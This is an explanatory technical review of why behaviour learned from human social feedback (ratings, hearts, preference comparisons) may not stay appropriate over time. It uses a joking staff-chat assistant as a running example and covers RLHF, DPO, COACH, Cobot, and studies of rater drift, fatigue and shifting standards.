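# Stability over time of behaviour learned from human social feedback

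## What is learned from people's social feedback, and what does reinforcement learning assume about it?

Machines can learn how to behave among people from social feedback, the signals people give to show whether they approve of how a system behaves towards them. Examples include star ratings, praise, scolding, and choices between two responses. Most methods for using these signals come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards that follow. The standard theory assumes that the rule determining those rewards stays fixed. But people get tired, change their minds, and judge the same behaviour differently in different situations, and the standards of their communities change. They may therefore no longer approve of behaviour they approved of when the machine learned it.

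*Not Human, Funnier* (2026) describes the perception of humour as "highly subjective and context-dependent", which makes it a convenient everyday example. Suppose a company adds an assistant to its staff chat that answers questions and sometimes jokes, and people react with a heart, a thumbs-down or silence. After a month, it jokes in 60% of its replies on Friday afternoons and in 2% of its replies to people who report a fault. Those probabilities are part of its policy, the learned rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The assistant learned them from a reward function, which assigns a number to an action in a situation, for example +1 for a heart, -1 for a thumbs-down and 0 for silence. Training adjusts the policy to make the total reward over time as large as possible.

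People's reactions, such as a heart or silence, also reflect norms. A norm is a community's shared expectation about which behaviour is acceptable in which situation. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) traces norms to conventional patterns of sanctioning, meaning what people in a group habitually reward and punish. Norms can be explicit, such as a line in the staff handbook against jokes about redundancies, or implicit, such as an unwritten rule against teasing a colleague in front of a client. The assistant can infer implicit norms only from people's reactions.

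*The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (2025), a review of comedy machines for live performance, describes Heather Knight's stage robot, which told jokes that people had written. The robot tracked the audience's response to each line with cameras and used that response to pick the next joke. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) turns users' reactions to a chatbot's responses in ordinary use, such as a heart, into a 1 or a 0 that can be used in training.

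### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning usually describes an agent and its surroundings with a Markov decision process. It has these parts:

- a set of states, each a description of the situation ("Friday, 4 p.m., question answered, two people in the channel");
- a set of actions (joke, answer plainly, ask a question back);
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action in the present one (after a joke, the thread wanders off topic three times in ten);
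- a reward function, which gives a number for the step from one state to the next by way of that action.

"Markov" means that the present state and action settle the odds of what comes next, so that the earlier history adds nothing. At each step the agent observes the state, picks an action according to its policy, lands in a new state and receives a reward. Its aim is to maximise the expected return, which Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, define as the sum of future rewards, each shrunk by a discount factor γ for every step of delay:

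G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a heart received as the third reward from now counts 0.81 times as much as one received as the next reward. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, and much of the theory is about under what conditions and how fast an algorithm finds such a policy.

Three assumptions in this picture matter for social feedback.

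First, reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward function, which takes a state and an action as inputs but not the date. Such a process is called stationary, meaning that the rule governing it does not change over time. The rule may include chance, so if a joke earns a heart seven times in ten both this month and next year, the feedback is still stationary. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the assumption to the field's origins in control engineering, where a given state and action do return a given number, and objects that human preferences "constantly drift". The textbook's companion *Lecture 8* adds that the guarantees of reinforcement learning presuppose a single reward in closed form, so they do not carry over when developers apply its algorithms to human preferences.

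Second, reinforcement learning assumes that the state contains everything the reward depends on. This is not true in the staff chat. The log doesn't record that someone in the channel has just had bad news, so two states that look identical to the assistant can bring opposite reactions, and it can learn only an average for them. The log is missing context, which here means the features of a situation that bear on whether a behaviour is appropriate, such as who is present, where and on what occasion. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that feedback depends on when and where an interaction takes place and on the norms around it. Their example is a doctor, who may judge information from an AI system more carefully than the average user of a phone assistant does. In the notation of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the true reward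 is an uncertain quantity whose distribution depends on the preference data, the human or institutional context and the context of deployment.

These two assumptions are hard to separate. Suppose jokes stop earning hearts on the day the company announces redundancies. If the state includes the announcement, the reward function has only received a new input, but if the state omits it, the reward function appears to have changed. For the extra rewards that designers add to speed up learning, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) similarly distinguishes revising a rule from evaluating an unchanged rule on a changing input, even though the numbers vary in both cases.

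Stationarity can in principle be preserved by including everything in the state, even the date. In practice, the designer would have to know in advance which facts will matter. A state that contains the date also never recurs, so experience of it teaches nothing about tomorrow unless the learner can tell which features carry over. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) instead replaces the single reward function with a family of reward functions, and the active one can change from step to step.

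Third, reinforcement learning assumes that a higher average reward means better behaviour. This is a version of Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts it among the field's implicit assumptions, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out to specify what goals must be like for it to hold. Adding up social reactions can Favour behaviour that hurts someone. If each reaction counts as plus or minus one, a joke that amuses nine colleagues and humiliates the tenth scores 8, while a plain answer that nobody reacts to scores 0, so the joke is rated the better act. This problem would remain even if nobody ever changed their mind. When people do change their minds, the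 period over which rewards are averaged also matters, because a policy that was best on average over the past two years may suit neither the first year nor the second.

### Feedback as a live reward

Social feedback enters training in two main ways. In the more direct one, a person watches the agent and rewards it as it acts. Akalin and Loutfi's survey includes a robot that adapted its style of speech to button presses worth +1 or -1, and a Sony AIBO robot dog whose trainer caressed it to show approval and tapped it to show disapproval. Users of LambdaMOO, a text-based online world, similarly rewarded and punished a software agent called Cobot.

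A common way to learn from such signals is Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the return it can expect from each action in each state, and after every reward it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just experienced. Ignoring later rewards, suppose the assistant values a Friday joke at 0.5 and corrects this estimate by a tenth of the error each time. A thumbs-down, worth -1, moves the estimate to 0.5 + 0.1 × (-1 - 0.5) = 0.35. After a few more, the assistant will value a plain answer more highly than the joke.

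Treating a button press as a reward is one interpretation, and designers have tried others. Bahrpeyma contrasts two well-known methods, TAMER and COACH. TAMER trains a model of the person's signals and picks the action for which the model predicts the most approval. COACH treats the signal as an advantage, a measure of how much better the action was than what the agent currently tends to do. Under COACH's interpretation, a trainer may reasonably praise a clumsy first pun and ignore the same pun a month later, when the agent should be doing better. A fixed reward function cannot represent this change, because the pun and the situation are the same and only the agent's general competence has changed.

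### Feedback as stored comparisons

Giving rewards live takes a lot of people's time when an agent needs thousands of hours of experience to learn. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore asked people to compare short clips of the agent's behaviour. A person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better, that they were equal, or that they could not be compared. The researchers stored each usable judgement with its two clips and trained a network to predict the choices. The agent learned to maximise the reward that the network predicted. Such a network is called a reward model because it is trained on human judgements to predict how people would rate a response.

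The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula of 1952. It supposes that each option has a hidden score r and gives the probability that a person prefers option A to option B as

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Suppose a reward model scores the reply with a joke at 2 and the plain reply at 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the joke is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Lambert points out that only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If the person chose the joke, the penalty is 0.31. If the person chose the plain reply, which the model gave a probability of 27%, the penalty is 1.31, and training moves the two scores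 closer together.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this to language models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on good examples of the task. They then have it write pairs of answers to the same prompts, ask people to choose between them, and fit a reward model to those choices. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Finally, developers train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, minus a penalty for moving too far from where it started. They include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only for text resembling what its raters saw.

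Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. For any reward function r, the best policy under a penalty for departing from the starting model multiplies that model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to one. Rearranging this equation expresses an answer's reward in terms of how much more probable the trained policy makes it than the starting model did, plus a rescaling term. That term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula lets developers train the policy on people's choices in one step. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with larger corrections for pairs that the policy currently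 ranks the wrong way round.

None of these formulas contains a date. A training record in Rafailov and colleagues' account consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that DPO treats the reward as fixed for a given prompt and answer. Suppose 100 employees compare the joke with the plain reply in January, and 80 prefer the joke. In June another 100 make the same comparison, and 20 prefer it. Pooled, the joke wins 100 times out of 200, so the best-fitting scores are equal and the model predicts 50%, which is wrong for both months. A staff that had been evenly split all year would have produced the same 200 records, so more careful fitting cannot distinguish the two cases.

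The standard model treats disagreement as noise. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since raters make some mistakes however obvious the choice. They also warned that their estimated reward function might be non-stationary, and chose learning algorithms that can cope with that. But the estimate can change simply because more comparisons have come in, even if the raters' preferences have not changed. Some methods do make the preference model account for time. The simplest give older comparisons less weight, as *Controllable AI* (2026) mentions in its discussion of stale rewards.

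Deployed chat systems mix the two routes. Users react with hearts and thumbs during a conversation, and developers store those reactions for later use. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production system whose developers train models to predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up or keep talking, and use the predictions as additional scores when ranking candidate responses. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains on a fixed set of user conversations and presents a continually updated model as the next step. How long a reaction stays in use therefore depends on the developer as much as on the method. *Lecture 8* attributes the problem with unstable preferences to the practice of collecting a label once and training on it repeatedly.

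### Four things that can change

Suppose the assistant's jokes get half as many heart reactions in autumn as they did in spring. At least four different changes could cause this drop, and they call for different responses.

People may give feedback less often as learning progresses, and Akalin and Loutfi name boredom and fatigue as reasons. If silence scores 0, the average reward for joking then shrinks even though everyone likes the jokes as much as before. If four in five of those who react approve, the average reaction is worth 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6. The joke earns 0.3 on average when half the audience reacts, but only 0.06 when a tenth does. If praise and complaints decline at the same rate for every action, the ranking of actions stays the same and the policy needs no correction. The ranking can change if satisfied people stop giving feedback before irritated people do.

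Preference drift is a change over time in which of two responses people prefer. For example, if one colleague has heard enough puns and now picks the plain reply, the assistant should joke less with that colleague and carry on as before with the others. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes human preferences as neither homogeneous nor static. Differences between people and changes over time are easy to confuse in pooled data, because if different people answer in January and June, the average can move even though nobody's preferences have changed.

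The average reward for a behaviour can change without anyone changing their opinion, because the mix of situations may change. Suppose a joke earns +0.8 on a quiet afternoon and -0.4 while people are dealing with a fault. If three quarters of conversations happen on quiet afternoons, joking earns 0.75 × 0.8 - 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5 on average. If only a quarter do, the average falls to -0.1. An assistant that can tell the two situations apart should keep its policy, whereas one that cannot will stop joking altogether, even on quiet afternoons.

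The community may instead change what it accepts. After the redundancies, jokes about workload are no longer acceptable, and even people who still find them funny in private stop reacting with a heart. Newcomers who never knew the old custom also withhold the heart, which is one sign that the norm has changed and not just a few individuals' taste. The assistant should now behave differently towards everyone, including people who have never given it feedback.

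Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, recommend asking not only what has changed but also how the change unfolds and how visible it is to the learner. An assistant can't tell from the number of hearts alone how a norm is changing. The norm may shift in a day, with a memo that the assistant could read, or over two years without anyone remarking on it. It may also shift back, making feedback that looked obsolete useful again.

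A behaviour can stay the same while its appropriateness changes. The assistant may tell the same workload joke with the same probability in March and October, even though the joke has become tactless by October. Its behaviour can also change when people's preferences have not. Staff may welcome Friday jokes as much as ever while the assistant's probability of telling one falls from 60% to 10%, because people grew lazy about pressing hearts or because the developer replaced the underlying model. An assistant that stops telling workload jokes in the same month its colleagues do has changed its behaviour and remained appropriate. Comparing a system's answers at two dates therefore measures only whether its policy has changed. Assessing whether its behaviour is still appropriate requires new judgements at each date from the people it deals with at that time.

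## Why do people's rewards for the same behaviour change?

Between May and October 2000, Cobot, the software agent that LambdaMOO's users rewarded and punished, learned what its keenest trainers liked, yet its average reward fell. People's reactions to a behaviour depend not only on whether they like it, but also on what the system did before, how often they have recently seen something worse, and how tired they are of giving feedback. A falling average reward, which is usually a sign of failure in reinforcement learning, therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is failing to learn what people like.

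### Cobot's falling reward

In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues placed the agent Cobot in LambdaMOO's Living Room, a public chat room that usually held five to twenty people. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, introduce two users to each other, comment on the mood of the room, raise a topic in one of four ways, or start a roll call in one of two ways. A roll call is a LambdaMOO word game in which someone announces, say, that they are tired of a news story, and everyone who agrees joins in.

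Users could type commands to reward or punish Cobot, which also counted gestures such as a hug or a spank but gave them less weight. Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and chose its actions by mixing the policies of the users present. Isbell and colleagues chose this design because users have different tastes, a single policy that kept track of some 250 people would have needed far more data, and the most active trainers would otherwise have decided how Cobot treated everyone.

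In five months Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions. Users rewarded or punished only 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 did so 20 times or fewer, and for most users the learned policy stayed close to choosing at random. User M, however, gave feedback on 594 actions and clearly preferred roll calls. Cobot's policy for User M chose them with probability 0.99, compared with 0.22 under random choice. User S gave feedback on 69 actions and preferred comments on the mood of the room, which Cobot's policy for User S chose with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 under random choice. When User M came into the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted strongly towards roll calls.

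Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations for why the average reward still fell. One is that users became bored. Novelty matters a lot in LambdaMOO, and a feature that delights people when it is introduced may irritate them later. Psychologists call a weakening reaction to repetition habituation. The other explanation is that once Cobot behaved as users wished, they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish its occasional mistakes.

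The data support the second explanation, silence, better than boredom. Both the net reward, in which punishments cancel out rewards, and the total amount of feedback, regardless of its sign, fell. If users had mainly turned against Cobot's actions, punishments would have replaced rewards and the total could have held steady. Users M and S also gave feedback less often as the experiment went on, although Cobot was learning to do what they wanted.

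Isbell and colleagues rely mostly on their own experience of LambdaMOO for evidence of boredom, and they say the effect is hard to quantify there. The clearest sign of it in their data comes from User O, who especially disliked roll calls when there had already been several or when Cobot repeated an old one. Cobot could learn this dislike as a fixed rule because its description of the situation recorded such repetition. The description did not record how many months a user had been listening to roll calls, so boredom that built up over months would have looked like a change in the reward function.

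Silence doesn't prove satisfaction either, because users who lose interest also go silent. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which Knox and colleagues deliberately made the agent behave worse whenever a trainer's feedback slackened. The trainers then gave more feedback, although the agent's performance suffered. This suggests that many of the silent trainers were still watching but had nothing to correct. Motivation also plays a part. In earlier work by Li and colleagues, trainers gave more feedback when the agent showed them how its performance compared with that of other people's agents.

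### Rewarding improvement

If trainers fall silent once an agent behaves well, their feedback depends on the agent's current policy as well as its latest action. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested for this dependence by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square along the shortest route that avoided the green squares. After every step, the workers gave feedback on a slider from -50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

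The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds, one group of workers saw a "bad" dog that walked straight through the green squares, another saw an "alright" dog that avoided them but took a detour, and a third saw a "good" dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the workers' reactions to the first step of that round, which was identical for everyone. Workers who had watched the bad dog gave that step an average of 9.8, compared with -18.3 from those who had watched the alright dog and -10.8 from those who had watched the good dog.

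So workers praised the same step in the same place when it was an improvement and criticised it when it was not. If people measured improvement precisely, the workers who had seen the good dog get worse should have been the harshest, but their scores did not differ significantly from those of the workers who had seen no change. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly reports that people give more positive feedback when they notice the agent improving.

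MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the advantage function describes such feedback better than a reward function does. It is defined as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. V(s) is the average of these Q values, weighted by how often the policy chooses each action. The advantage is therefore positive if an action is better than the agent's average in that state, and negative if it is worse.

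Take the assistant in the staff chat, and suppose that on a Friday afternoon a joke is worth 1 and a plain answer 0. The advantage of each reply depends on how often the assistant already jokes:

| Probability of a joke | V | Advantage of a joke | Advantage of a plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 | -0.10 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 | -0.60 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 | -0.99 |

A colleague whose reactions follow the advantage function will praise the assistant's first few jokes but hardly react once it jokes almost every time. Little reaction is then the correct signal, because the assistant has nothing left to improve. The last column shows that the colleague still likes the jokes, since a plain answer would now disappoint them.

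Feedback that follows the advantage function can also change from praise to criticism for the same behaviour. Suppose a plain answer is worth 0, a clumsy pun 1 and a good joke 2. If the assistant nearly always answers plainly, V is close to 0 and the pun has an advantage of about 1. If it nearly always tells good jokes, V is close to 2 and the same pun has an advantage of about -1. The workers who trained the virtual dog treated its detour in much the same way.

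### Silence is not a reward of zero

An algorithm that treats every reaction as a reward, including this silence, can unlearn a behaviour that everyone still likes. Suppose the assistant, again using Q-learning with corrections of a tenth, values a Friday joke at 0.5 and a plain answer at 0.2. Its colleagues are happy with the jokes but have stopped pressing the heart. If silence counts as a reward of 0, each joke lowers the estimate for jokes by a tenth, and after nine jokes it has fallen to 0.19. The plain answer now has the higher value, so the assistant favours it. If its colleagues then miss the jokes and start rewarding them again, the assistant's behaviour could swing back and forth although nobody's preferences have changed.

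COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues designed around the advantage function, avoids this problem. It changes the policy in proportion to the feedback, so positive feedback makes an action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged. MacGlashan and colleagues proved that if trainers give feedback equal to the advantage, the algorithm converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve. Real trainers can't see the policy, so they have to estimate it from the behaviour they have seen.

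They also compared COACH with TAMER, which chooses actions by predicting how much people will approve of them. A small wheeled robot had to learn to stay still whenever it could see a ball, and to drive forward if it could see only a cylinder. With TAMER, the trainer taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, and then taught it to drive forward. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer gave it a single reward for this, and it drove off. The single reward had lowered TAMER's estimate of the approval for staying, so driving forward now had the higher prediction. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

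In the same study, COACH learned five behaviours on the robot, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned only the three that did not require combining simpler behaviours, and it tended to forget what it had learned earlier. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to take advantage of COACH's design. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* later extended COACH to the game Minecraft, where the agent had to learn from raw images.

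COACH depends on people giving the kind of feedback it was designed for, but some trainers may mean their signals as rewards. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed the algorithm under three types of feedback: rewards, advantages, and comments on which action the agent should choose. They found that COACH can behave sub-optimally with these types of feedback, and proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges under all three.

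People can also stop giving feedback because they have given up. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes into matching holes. They could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they thought it was about to make a mistake. The robot was set to succeed without help in 75% of its attempts for half of the people and 25% for the other half. People supervising the worse robot more often withheld corrections that it needed. Some learning methods treat a missing correction as approval, so they would have learned that the mistakes were acceptable. COACH would have learned nothing from the missing corrections, which is safer but leaves the mistakes in place.

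An algorithm can instead try to learn what each person's silence means. Li and colleagues describe one, by Loftin and others, that takes the trainer's teaching strategy into account. Silence probably means disapproval from someone who usually rewards good actions and ignores bad ones, but approval from someone who only ever punishes. Loftin's algorithm learned faster than algorithms that treated feedback as a numerical reward. But a trainer's strategy may also change, for instance from praising every good action to only correcting mistakes.

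### Fewer bad cases, stricter judges

The virtual dog's trainers compared its behaviour with what it had done before. People's standards can also shift when the mix of things they are judging changes, even if they are not teaching anyone. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* that when examples of a category become rare, people start to include things they previously left out.

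In the first study, students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and said whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, 50% of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other group, this share stayed at 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% by the 351st dot and stayed there. The first group judged the same shades the same way at the beginning and the end, but the second group came to call shades blue that it had earlier called not blue.

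The researchers then tried to eliminate the effect. They told students that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to judge consistently, and offered $10 to the five most consistent participants. They also made the change abrupt instead of gradual. The effect persisted every time, although it was weaker with the bonus. When blue dots became more common instead, students became less willing to call a dot blue.

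The effect also appeared in judgements that resemble social feedback more closely. When threatening faces became rare, students began to see milder faces as threatening. In another study, 84 students played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow 240 proposed experiments. For one group, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. This group rejected ambiguous proposals more often by the end than at the start. One such proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. The group for whom the share stayed the same did not become stricter.

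These results suggest that as a system improves, people may start to object to behaviour they used to accept, so their ratings could understate the improvement. Suppose that in January, 20 of every 100 jokes the assistant tells are hurtful, 20 are borderline and 60 are harmless. Its colleagues give a thumbs-down to all the hurtful jokes and 5 of the borderline ones, or 25 in total. The developer trains the assistant on this feedback, and in June 4 of every 100 jokes are hurtful, 20 are borderline and 76 are harmless. By January's standard, the assistant should get 9 thumbs-down. But if people now object to 12 of the borderline jokes because hurtful ones have become rare, it gets 16. The number of thumbs-down then falls by only 9 instead of 16, which makes the improvement look much smaller than it is.

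Training on the June feedback would then teach the assistant to avoid jokes that the same people accepted in January. If this made borderline jokes rare, people might start objecting to even milder ones. This is an inference from laboratory studies in which nobody was rating an AI system. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) raises the similar possibility that a classifier may change how people judge borderline cases by changing how common certain items are.

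However, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that many earlier studies, mostly of visual search, found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target, whereas the students judging dots became more willing. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern of misses among people labelling data. In one of its studies, when only 10% of items were targets, the average person missed 51.1% of them. Combining more people's judgements did not reduce the misses in that case, because a majority vote can't correct an error that most people make.

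If the assistant's colleagues behaved like these labellers, they would overlook some of the four hurtful jokes in June instead of objecting to more of the borderline ones. The developer would then have the opposite problem, because a reward model trained on their reactions would learn that some hurtful jokes are fine. The two lines of research differ in that a search target is either there or not, while nobody can say exactly where blue begins. Social feedback involves both kinds of judgement, since a joke may contain an insult that a busy reader overlooks, or it may be a borderline case where people's standards can move.

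### Do people become stricter with AI systems?

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, provide direct evidence from people judging AI. They used data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people write a prompt, see answers from two language models whose names are hidden until after the vote, and vote for the better one, a tie, or "both are bad". To hold the systems constant, they kept only votes on pairs of models that had not changed, such as dated versions that companies had promised not to alter. This left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

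For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Chen and colleagues found that individual voters became stricter over time, so the change between 2023 and 2024 did not come only from stricter people joining the site. Among 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. Newcomers were also stricter from the start. For each month later that a voter joined, their first recorded vote on a given pair was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad".

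Harder prompts could in principle have the same effect, because an unchanged model will fail more often on them. The rise remained when Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, content and difficulty of prompts, and it also appeared among easy prompts in English. The researchers had to rely on labels for difficulty because the data did not include the text of the prompts. They also identified voters by network address, which several people may share.

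These results support the prediction that people become stricter as AI systems improve, but they don't show that the mechanism is the one Levari and colleagues studied. In the dot experiment, students' standards shifted because of what they had seen in that session. On Chatbot Arena, people did not become harsher right after seeing a stronger model, and newcomers were stricter before they had judged anything there. Chen and colleagues suggest that people's standards follow the general progress of AI, much of which they experience elsewhere. Across the whole site, rising standards roughly offset the improvement in models. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to win about 78% of the time against one from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes rose only from 19.4% to 20.6%.

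How much people's feedback changed depended heavily on what they were asked to judge. In 2024, while "both are bad" votes were rising by 1.91 points a month, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. People became harder to satisfy but continued to prefer the same answers. Comparisons like those used in RLHF may therefore be less sensitive to rising standards than thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, but they do not protect against preference drift.

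Chen and colleagues also show how to correct for rising standards. If people keep judging some models that never change, a rise in complaints about those models measures how much stricter people have become. Subtracting the monthly change estimated from other models reduced the average model's apparent decline from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company could make the same correction for its assistant by occasionally asking staff to rate replies from an old version, without telling them which version they are reading.

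Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their study of the robot arm. People reacted more sensitively to poor movements by the more competent robot, at least when its movements made its goal reasonably easy to predict, and they more often gave it corrections it did not need. The researchers had expected people to trust this robot and to correct it later. Each person supervised only one kind of robot, so the study does not show how one person's standards change as a robot improves. The robot also only appeared to learn. Still, the results suggest that people may give a system their most demanding feedback when the system already performs well and needs that feedback least.

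### Tired teachers

People may also judge less carefully because they are tired. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a study in which teachers became frustrated and bored when an agent kept asking them questions over a long period. Some said they had begun to "turn their brain off". A learning system that asks for feedback whenever it is uncertain may therefore lower the quality of the answers it gets.

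Fatigue can show up in the data as longer runs of identical labels. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. On average, they gave the same label 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row at first, and 1.7 to 1.9 times by the sixth and seventh batches. Runs of five or more identical labels became more common from the fifth batch, mainly for two of the three people, and agreement between labellers fell most steeply in the same batches. With only three people the evidence is limited, but developers could easily run the same check on their own data.

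A decline in effort can have causes other than fatigue. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) measured how people teaching a robot responded to five rounds of positive feedback. After the first round, 54% of the people in one group increased their teaching, but only 29% did after the fifth. In a group that received a different form of feedback, the share fell from 47% to 27%. The teachers may have been tired, grown used to the positive feedback, or concluded that the robot had learned enough.

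For training, it matters whether tiredness affects all responses equally. If raters press buttons at random late in the day, a developer can compensate by collecting more ratings. But if the assistant's developer always shows raters the old version in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, a difference in the scores may come from the time of day. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in raters' state systematically distort preference data, and that this distortion carries over into the reward model and the language model trained with it.

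### Shifting scales

People's ratings on a scale can also change because they have to decide what a 7 means and may decide differently later. One reason is that they judge each thing against the last one they saw. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), people rated a cute robot as cuter when they saw it after an ordinary one (4.29) than when they saw it first (3.71). They rated the ordinary robot as less cute when they saw it after the cute one (2.43) than when they saw it first (3.14). They also gave whichever robot they saw first a higher overall rating than the second. Individual ratings varied widely, so these differences are only suggestive.

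In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) measured how much people's use of a rating scale shifts in about half an hour. They showed 90 online workers 200 three-second clips of a robot trying to press a button. Half the workers rated each clip as good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10. The researchers did not tell the workers that the second hundred clips were identical to the first.

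Workers who chose between good and bad gave a clip the same rating both times in 76.3% of cases. Those who used the longer scale did so in only 25.2% of cases, but their two ratings were no more than two points apart in 77.7%. For 74 of the 90 workers, the average rating also changed by more than 0.5 on the longer scale or by more than five percentage points in the share of "good" ratings. Some of these changes could be due to chance, but by a stricter statistical test, 15 of the 45 workers with two options and 27 of the 45 with the longer scale rated the second hundred clips differently from the first.

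Most of the workers whose averages changed became more generous, unlike the voters on Chatbot Arena. Yu and colleagues suggest that the workers had expected the robot to do well at such a simple task. The result suggests that people don't always become stricter with experience. But with only one repetition, the study can't separate lasting changes in standards from the ordinary inconsistency that other repeated-judgement studies measure.

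To make such ratings usable, Yu and colleagues developed a method called STEADY. It assumes that each person has a range of numbers for behaviour they like and another for behaviour they don't, and it works out these ranges from the ratings themselves:

1. It divides the person's first 20 ratings into a positive and a negative group, depending on whether they are above the person's average.
2. It tries each new rating in both groups and keeps it in the one that leaves the two groups further apart.
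3. It gives the rating more or less weight depending on where it lies relative to the centres of the groups.
4. If a rating could plausibly belong to either group, it moves the lowest positive rating or the highest negative one across to reduce the overlap.

A generous colleague might give good jokes a 9 and poor ones a 7. A rule that counts every score above 5 as approval would treat the poor jokes as successes. STEADY would put the 7s in the negative group, because 7 is a low score for this person.

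Yu and colleagues tested STEADY by training a separate TAMER agent on each worker's ratings and running it on the robot. Scores on the task could range from -50 to 14. Agents trained on ratings processed with STEADY earned on average 4.22 points more than those trained on good-or-bad ratings, and 5.12 more than those trained on the original numbers. The STEADY agents also did better than agents trained with a simpler method that compared each rating with the average of the last 20.

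STEADY is better suited to differences between people than to slow changes within one person. It keeps adding ratings to the same two groups and has no rule for discarding old ones. If the generous colleague became stricter over a year and started giving good jokes a 7, STEADY might count those 7s as disapproval for some time. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study long-term changes. STEADY also can't identify why a rating has fallen. A 7 instead of a 9 may mean that the joke was worse, that the colleague has heard it too often, or that the assistant's other jokes have improved.

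## How does the right behaviour depend on the situation?

People's standards can shift with what they have recently seen, but their judgements also vary because the same behaviour can be welcome in one situation and offensive in another. If a system can't tell the situations apart, a change in how often each occurs can look like a change in people's standards.

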